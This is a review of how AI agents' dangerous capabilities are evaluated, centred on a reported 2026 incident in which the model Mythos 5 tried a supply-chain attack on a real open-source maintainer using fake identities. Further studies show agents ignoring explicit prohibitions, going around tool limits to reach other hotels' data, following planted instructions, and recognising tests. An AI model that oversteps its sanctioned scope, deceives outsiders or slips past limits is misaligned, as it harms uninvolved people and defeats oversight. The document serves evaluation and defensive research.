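If a model completes a task, it must have had the ability to do so. A success therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. A failure sets no matching upper bound, because the model might have succeeded under other conditions. Let *S*(*t*, *b*, *g*) be a model's success rate on a task with tools *t*, budget *b* and safeguards *g*. Its full ability on that task is the highest rate that any combination allows:

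ability = max *S*(*t*, *b*, *g*) ≥ *S*(the combination tested)

A finding that a model cannot do something shows only that the model did not do it with the tools, budget and safeguards used in the test. For example, an evaluator who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Equifax network with only a shell would have missed what it could do with Incalmo.

The computation budget can also change a test's result in ways that are easy to miss, as AISI's tests on its cyber ranges showed. AISI later found that raising the usual limits on computation also changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving, so a fixed limit can distort a trend as well as a single score.

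Safeguards can prevent a measurement altogether. A safeguard in OpenAI's programming interface prevented Singer and colleagues from testing several OpenAI models with Incalmo. It would be misleading to treat those models' absence from the results as evidence about their ability to attack a network, or to count a refusal as a failed attempt.

Even under fixed conditions, a few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about an 11% chance of failing ten in a row. A model that fails might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

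Successes need checking too. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the flag by a route the designers didn't intend has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one the test was meant to measure.

### What evaluators give the model

In its first published results, AISI (2024) gave models a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor for capture-the-flag exercises. It added specialist software for the harder exercises, to match what human contestants have. This is a sensible minimum, since a person without those programs would fail many of the exercises too. But the SWE-agent experiments showed that tools that suit people don't necessarily suit a language model, so a test that gives a model the same tools as people may still underestimate its ability.

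AISI has since treated the harness as something evaluators need to develop. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new agent harnesses as well as new tests, and in July 2025 it published a protocol for elicitation experiments. From its work with Irregular, AISI concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

Shared standards are still at an early stage. An international network of government institutes, including those of the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outside evaluators also tend to have limited time and model access, so they can more easily miss a capability.

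To interpret a negative result, a reader needs to know at least the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. Without the budget, for example, the reader can't tell whether an agent gave up or ran out of tokens.

### The July 2026 incident

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, each time on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. Both choices were common in such tests because evaluators wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the model.

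In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. None occurred in the 44 runs with the other five models.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It also used fake identities it had created to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. The maintainer refused the code.

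AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the actions in the nine Mythos 5 runs affected real people and organisations. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can lose time dealing with a fake contributor without suffering lasting damage.

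Nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued came from one agent's single line of activity.

The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. This isolation protected AISI but not the public, because the agents could contact outsiders through a connection that AISI had deliberately left open. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

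### Network access and the model's conduct

Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer. But access doesn't explain why it attacked them, since the agents in most other runs stayed within the exercise.

The task itself probably contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI also had not told the agents not to use the internet in this way or to deceive people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

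*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's October report, examined the model's part in the incident by replaying it. During a long task, the harness summarizes the agent's earlier work so that it fits in the context window. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access made up a realistic reply to every tool call.

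The researchers added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was live. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparations as well as attempts. But when the researchers asked it directly, with only about four statements added, it answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same mismatch between words and actions with simpler tools, and this result extends it to a long task and a much stronger model.

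The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued attacking in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that an explicit prohibition did not always work. But the prohibition reduced the number of attacks from 25 to 3, which suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented much of the behaviour in July. Under these conditions, an evaluator who relied on instructions alone could still expect an attack in roughly one run in eight.

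To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the team wrote 100 other simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a cybersecurity challenge with a defined target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. For runs where a model didn't try, the table shows the main reason found in its written reasoning.

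| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

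All eight models appeared to have internet access, so the large differences between them must come mainly from the models themselves. An attack could affect real people only if the model had network access, but whether an attack happened at all depended largely on how the model behaved.

Like any other negative result, the low scores hold only for the conditions tested. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might try where the attack was easier. In 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8's long reasoning filled its context window before it reached the turn limit, so its 8% score could have been higher in a longer test.

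The newer Anthropic models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models believe are real.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. Its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated. Even so, the attacks were outside the scope of its instructions.

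Simulated tools thus make a test safer, because nobody gets hurt whatever the agent requests, but less accurate, because a strong model may recognise the simulation. Evaluators cannot dismiss bad behaviour whenever a model claims to be in a simulation, because Mythos 5 claimed that a real maintainer was simulated. It gave invalid reasons for such claims more often than any other model in the comparison. For instance, it argued that the maintainer must be artificial because of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

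### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They had better reason than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test to think their targets were simulated.

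Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident occurred in one of them. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The January 2026 incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so evaluators need to check that a network is closed instead of assuming that the settings worked.

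OpenAI also had to pause work because of a containment failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI reported that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

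OpenAI's rule covers training, not the kind of tests AISI runs. During training, a developer can often use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. An evaluator trying to reproduce an attacker's working conditions loses more by disconnecting the agent.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was then able to resume most of its work. Evaluators must now justify giving an agent internet access, which was previously standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also planned extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

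Controlling access more finely takes more than a list of permitted websites. GitHub, where Mythos 5 submitted its code, also hosts many of the programs that an agent might legitimately need to download, so a list that included GitHub would have allowed both the downloads and the submission. The controls have to distinguish between reading from a site and posting to it, as NIST's access grid does for tools. Evaluators can also install programs before a test begins, but then they have to guess what the agent will need. A wrong guess may matter less for models such as those in the Zero Energy test, which built or repaired their own tools.

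Live monitoring could have shortened the three days before AISI noticed the attack, but a monitor can misjudge an agent's actions. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an incident at Anthropic in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A block on outgoing messages applies regardless of how convincing the model's reasoning is.

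Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, takes a similar position on tests where agents can run code or use networks, and on tests where evaluators have reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It also advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, limit its permissions, issue passwords that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

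These measures apply least privilege to the test itself without necessarily weakening the agent's tools inside the range. An agent can have a full set of attack programs and a large budget while its network connections reach only the simulated company. It can't look things up online, download something unexpected or use outside services. This could make it fail some tasks it would otherwise complete, so a report on a closed test should list the lack of internet access among the test's conditions.

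### Which tools should inform a release decision

An evaluator advising on a model's release could test it with the tools in the developer's product, tools an outsider could assemble, or the best tools anyone has.

Testing with the product's own tools makes sense when the developer runs the harness and customers can't change it. It is also necessary for checking whether safeguards work in the version people will use. For example, Anthropic describes Fable 5 as another configuration of the same model as Mythos 5, but a test of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off can't show how often Fable 5 would refuse. The most relevant test for accidents also resembles ordinary use.

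Testing an agent with only its standard tools reveals little about deliberate misuse if customers can connect their own tools. Such a test of Claude Code would have missed the framework that the 2025 espionage group built around Claude Code.

Tests reflect the actual threat more closely when they use tools that an outsider could assemble. AISI roughly followed this standard in July, when it tried to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. It is hard to decide which outsider to imagine, because a lone criminal might download a public framework, while a state could pay a team to spend months building something better. The choice also goes out of date as new tools are released. Few outsiders could have assembled anything like Incalmo before its release made it available for anyone to download.

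A negative result is most useful when the model had the best available tools. If a model fails even with an expert toolkit and a generous budget, it will probably fail with whatever a typical attacker has. Developers need this kind of evidence to argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability, and in 2024 AISI published a template for such arguments about cyberattacks. Failure with an expert toolkit isn't conclusive, because the most elaborate tools aren't always the best for a particular model, as GPT-4o's trouble with the open terminal suggested. Evaluators therefore have to try several harnesses before calling one the best.

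A success with the best tools is harder to interpret, because the tools may have done most of the work. What matters for the release is how much danger the model adds:

added risk = P(harm if the model is released) − P(harm if it is not)

If a new model with Incalmo-like actions did no better than the short script in the Perry study, the test would have shown little added risk from the model, even if its score looked alarming. To estimate how much risk the model adds, the evaluator also has to test the toolkit with a script or an already public model.

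That comparison changes as public models improve. In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap persists, keeping a closed model from the public delays general access to its abilities by only months, but that may still give defenders enough time to fix the weaknesses it can find.

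The case for testing with the best tools is strongest for an open-weight release, because the developer can't withdraw the model when someone later publishes a better toolkit. The test has to allow for tools that don't exist yet, since even the best harness available on the day of release gives only a lower bound on the model's dangerous capabilities.

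## Testing whether a limit on tools reduces risk

If an agent with fewer tools fails to do harm, that doesn't prove the limit reduced risk. The agent might have failed with its usual tools too, might succeed on the next attempt, or might have lost the ability to do anything useful. To show that the limit made the difference, researchers have to compare agents that differ only in their tools. One of the most careful comparisons of this kind comes from ordinary programming.

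### A debugger in place of a shell

Programmers often look for bugs with a debugger, which pauses a running program so they can inspect its values. Most coding agents instead use a shell, rerunning the program repeatedly and reading its output. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) replaced coding agents' shell with pdb, the standard Python debugger.

Two open-weight models, Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B and GPT-OSS-120B, each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified three times with each interface. The prompts, budget, copy of the code, and tools for navigating, editing and testing stayed the same across interfaces. The table gives the average share of tasks solved in one run.

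| What the agent had | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger instead of the shell | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and debugger | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with the debugger lowered one model's score by 7 percentage points and the other's by 16. GPT-OSS also used about twice as many tokens per solved task with the debugger. Adding the debugger to the shell changed the score by less than 1.5 points, so an experiment that only added it would have suggested that the choice of interface hardly matters.

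The two main conditions also differed in when the agent could edit code. The agent with only a debugger could not edit code until it had used the debugger successfully, and this lock applied again each time the harness summarised the agent's progress and started a fresh context. Magnuson and colleagues added the lock because early versions of the agent kept changing files without inspecting anything. The agents with a shell had no such lock, so the lock may account for some of the difference in their results.

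Practice may also account for some of it. The researchers don't know how much training each model had with either tool, and they cite concurrent work in which training made models better at using a debugger. A safety limit that works only because a model is unfamiliar with its remaining tools could stop working once the model is trained to use them.

### A leak through the shell

In an early run, Nemotron used the shell to search the project's history, found the official repair and applied it. Magnuson and colleagues then removed the history from every copy of the code and added a check on commands that might look for it.

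A leak like this can distort a comparison between interfaces, because the agent with the more general tool gets credit for solving a problem when it has only found the answer. Leaks are hard to prevent when an agent has a shell, because designers have to think of everything on the machine that it shouldn't see. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, took similar precautions by deleting the project's history before each run and keeping the grading tests off the machine until the agent had finished. Magnuson and colleagues deliberately let their agents see the tests, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

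### Combining runs from two agents

Two interfaces might complement each other even if one has a higher average score. If an agent can solve some tasks only with a debugger and others only with a shell, a person with access to both could solve more tasks than the higher score indicates. This would matter a great deal for a dangerous capability, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

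Most of the debugger's apparent speciality in certain tasks came from the benefit of another attempt. On average, a Nemotron run with the debugger solved about 18 tasks that a run with the shell had missed, but a second run with the shell solved about 30 that the first had missed.

To make this comparison fairly, Magnuson and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of two runs solves a task. Suppose each agent has *n* runs on the task and *c* of them succeed. For two runs of the same agent, the estimate is

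1 − (*n* − *c*)(*n* − *c* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

The fraction is the share of possible pairs in which both runs fail. For one run from each of two agents, with *c*₁ and *c*₂ successes, the estimate is

1 − (*n* − *c*₁)(*n* − *c*₂) / *n*²

If the shell agent succeeds in two of its three runs on a task, any two of its runs include a success, so a pair of shell runs scores 1. If the debugger agent succeeds in only one of its three runs, a mixed pair, with one run from each agent, can be formed in nine ways. Two of these contain no success, because the shell agent's one failure can be paired with either of the debugger agent's two failures. The mixed pair therefore scores 1 − (1 × 2)/9, or about 0.78.

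Two shell runs could still both fail on a task with a score of 1. If the shell agent's true success rate were two in three, this would happen one time in nine. The estimate for a single task is therefore rough, but the errors average out over many tasks. This holds only if the runs are independent, and those in AISI's July tests were not.

Nemotron solved 62.7% of all 500 tasks with two shell runs and 60.3% with a mixed pair of runs. GPT-OSS solved 64.7% and 60.0%, respectively. For these models and tasks, a person with two attempts would solve more by using the shell twice.

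### Why one run is not enough

Before the main study, Magnuson and colleagues ran a preliminary trial with one attempt per task. Nemotron solved 285 of the 500 tasks with the debugger and 278 with the shell, so the debugger looked slightly better. GPT-OSS solved more with the shell, as it did in the main study.

Chance can easily produce a lead of seven tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on the same benchmark, with ten runs per task for each combination of model, harness and settings. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and small early differences then led the agent to a different approach.

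If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, and each interface gets *n* runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

*s* · √(2 / *n*)

When *s* is 1.5 points, a typical value in that study, chance alone often produces differences of up to about 4 points between single runs. This drops to about 2.4 points between averages of three runs and about 1.3 between averages of ten. The losses from replacing the shell are far larger than these chance differences, but the small gains from adding the debugger are not.

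Nemotron's score with the debugger fell from 57.0% in the preliminary trial to 49.6% in the main study, and GPT-OSS's fell from 52.2% to 40.3%. Repeated runs in the main study varied much less than that, so chance alone doesn't explain the drops, and something in the setup probably changed too. One possibility is the lock on editing, which the researchers added after some pilot runs.

Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. In a joint exercise by an international network of government AI institutes, uncertainty about success rates fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Extra attempts also can't show how an agent would do on different tasks.

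### Replacing tools as well as adding them

A study that adds a tool measures what the tool contributes to an agent that already has others. To test a limit, researchers also need to know how well the agent performs with what is left.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell with specific tools on office work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On 174 tasks in a simulated software company, Opus scored 69.4% with only a shell and 67.2% with a shell and 60 specific tools, a difference too small to detect reliably. With only the specific tools, it scored 44.9%. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. On a second benchmark, covering banking, consulting and law, replacing the shell with specific tools lowered scores by only 5 to 7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the type of work.

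The researchers also let the models write programs that could call the 60 tools but do nothing else. On the software-company tasks, Opus's score rose to 52.9%, while GPT-5.5's did not improve. This suggests that much of the shell's advantage on those tasks came from allowing actions the tools did not, and not just from combining many actions in one request. A better set of tools might have narrowed the gap.

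A test that removes one of an agent's tools can leave the agent able to do much the same things with another. Seah and colleagues removed either the shell tool or the Python tool from two models on capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts per task. Neither change had a significant overall effect on success. But both programs were still installed on the machine, so the models could run Python from the shell or shell commands from Python. The report recommends that future tests remove the programs themselves or block these workarounds.

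Counting tools can be a misleading way to judge whether a limit reduces risk. *Hackers or Hallucinators* cut an automated attack framework from 115 tools to 30, and its total score fell only from 58 to 55. This result can't show what would happen if the framework lost the few tools that matter most.

The measured effect of tools also depends on the test, so a result from one test may not hold on another. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an added layer of tools raised GPT-5.2's score on one set of security exercises from 54 to 68. On a simulated network, the same tools made no difference, and the agent still captured only two machines.

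Researchers can attribute a result to the interface only if everything else stays the same. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of routine network-management tasks, does this by replaying each randomly generated situation at every abstraction level with the same model, instructions, step and token limits, and simulated faults.

### Measuring harm and ordinary work together

An agent that can't do anything will pass every safety test, as two models did when the permission system CaMeL left them unable to complete any tasks.

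*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents by pairing each attack with an ordinary task. If the harmful task is to post something on a page, the ordinary one could be to post something harmless on the same page. A failed attack counts as a successful defence only if the agent can do the matching ordinary task. Otherwise, the paper attributes the failure to lack of ability.

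This removes one source of false reassurance, but it doesn't show whether people would still find the agent useful. To show that, researchers also have to report how much ordinary work the agent can still do through the restricted interface.

### Recording attempts as well as outcomes

Counting only completed harms misses failed attempts, as it did in the simulated bank. A model that tries and fails to cause harm may succeed once it becomes more capable, so failed attempts also help predict how long a limit is likely to last.

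*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents that control a computer attempted and completed harmful tasks after encountering malicious instructions online. Every agent attempted the harmful task more often than it completed it, and one attempted it in 92.5% of cases. Some agents never reached the page with the malicious instructions, which looked like safe behaviour, so the researchers ran a separate test that started the agent on that page.

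*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) shows why attempts matter when the tools change. Agents from several companies handled reservations for one hotel, on behalf of a user who also had access to two others. One version of the tool let the agent name any of the three hotels. A second had no hotel field and returned results only for the current hotel. A third worked like the first but came with an instruction not to look up other hotels. Some requests gave a plausible business reason for including another hotel.

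With the first version, agents responded to those requests by asking for another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and got it every time. When the tool had no field for the hotel, at least 24 of 56 agents still tried to get another hotel's data, and the tool never gave it to them. However, 12 of them got it by a route outside the tool, which a count of the tool's responses would have missed. The researchers found these cases in the server's log, not in the agents' accounts.

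With the added instruction, none of 33 agents tried to make the request. The true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and a different model might ignore the instruction. Leaving the field out of the tool prevents the request even if the model tries to make it, but doesn't help if the agent can get around the tool.

Narrowing a tool can also make attempts harder to count. When the agents used a standard protocol that enforced the form of each request, they had no valid way to ask for another hotel, so there were no attempts to record. Those trials are therefore weak evidence of what the models would have done with a broader tool.

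### Several models, and newer ones

The hotel study also shows how easily testing a single model can mislead, because the researchers' conclusion about model behaviour changed each time they added models from another developer or generation. When they planted instructions in the data or disguised them as orders from an administrator, Claude followed them in none of 26 trials with the first version of the tool. An older GPT model followed them in 18 of 36 trials and a Gemini model in 27 of 36. Three newer GPT models, added later, followed them in none of 30.

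In a larger comparison of web agents, Wu, Chen and colleagues also found that the model and the harness each significantly affected whether attacks succeeded, and that the harness's effect depended on the model. A harness that is relatively safe with one model may therefore be less safe with another, and averaging results over models can hide this.

Results also go out of date. In 2024, SWE-agent reported a gain of 10.7 points from better tools. In 2026, Yang, Yu and Desell compared three sets of coding tools, using Claude Code and Codex, and found that success rates differed by less than three points. The two studies used different tasks and tools, so they don't measure the decline exactly. Every set in the 2026 study could run code, so its result can't show that newer models would cope equally well with a limit that reduced what they could do.

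Repeating a test on a newer model helps only if the rest of the setup stays the same. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two penetration-testing agents. The older one ran Kimi K2.5 and needed a human operator, while the newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8 and was autonomous. Both the model and the harness changed, so, as the paper acknowledges, the comparison shows progress but can't establish what caused it.

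### The nearest studies on dangerous capabilities

To show that a limit on tools reduces risk, researchers need to test replacing tools as well as adding them, include both harmful and ordinary tasks, and measure both attempts and outcomes. They also need to run the tests repeatedly on several models, and test again as models improve. No published study appears to do all of this for a dangerous capability.

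The Incalmo study replaced the whole interface, removed parts of it one at a time and tested several models, but it didn't measure performance on ordinary tasks. Anthropic later repeated only part of the comparison, using newer models. Seah and colleagues tested two models on real security tasks with many repeated runs, but they didn't include ordinary tasks, and their restriction was easy to get around.

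*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with and without specialised tools on hazardous biological design tasks, scoring the designs against existing measurements. Average risk scores were higher with the tools, and the comparison accounted for refusals. But the study only added tools and never replaced any, and it included no ordinary tasks. The agents with tools also had more rounds to revise their answers. A control with the same number of rounds but no tools gave results too noisy to separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra rounds.

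The closest study is about attacks on websites. Some online services now offer interfaces that let an agent place an order or change an account without using the web pages. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 12 web applications with 44 known security flaws and built three such interfaces for each. They designed the interfaces around ordinary use, without looking at the flaws. A malicious user then asked Claude Code to carry out a known attack through each interface, with five attempts per request.

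| Interface | Flaws still exploitable | Ordinary workflows supported |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per documented operation | 42 of 44 | 46 of 50 |
| One tool per business task | 40 of 44 | 42 of 50 |
| One tool that accepts a plain-language query | 17 of 44 | 23 of 50 |

The query tool blocked the most attacks but supported only half as many ordinary workflows as the first interface. To separate these effects, Yang, Hu and colleagues looked at the 21 workflows that all three interfaces supported, which involved 17 of the flaws. Of these flaws, 16 were exploitable through the first interface, 15 through the second and 9 through the query tool. A narrower interface can therefore block some attacks without removing the workflow they exploit, mainly because it passes on only certain kinds of input.

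The choice of agent mattered much less. With one tool per business task, the number of flaws that Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build could exploit differed by at most two, and none of the differences came from refusals. A script with no agent could exploit the same 40 flaws as Claude Code through that interface, so the agent provided no protection.

This study has several limitations. The user supplied the attack, so the study tested whether an agent would pass on a known attack, not whether it could find or plan one. Only Claude Code tried all three interfaces, so it is unclear whether the query tool would block as much with another agent. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured everything once, with models from October 2026, and they recommend repeating such tests as models and interfaces change. Claude Code could not exploit 27 of the flaws through the query tool. The script also failed on 24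 of these but succeeded on the other three, so a better agent might exploit those three too.
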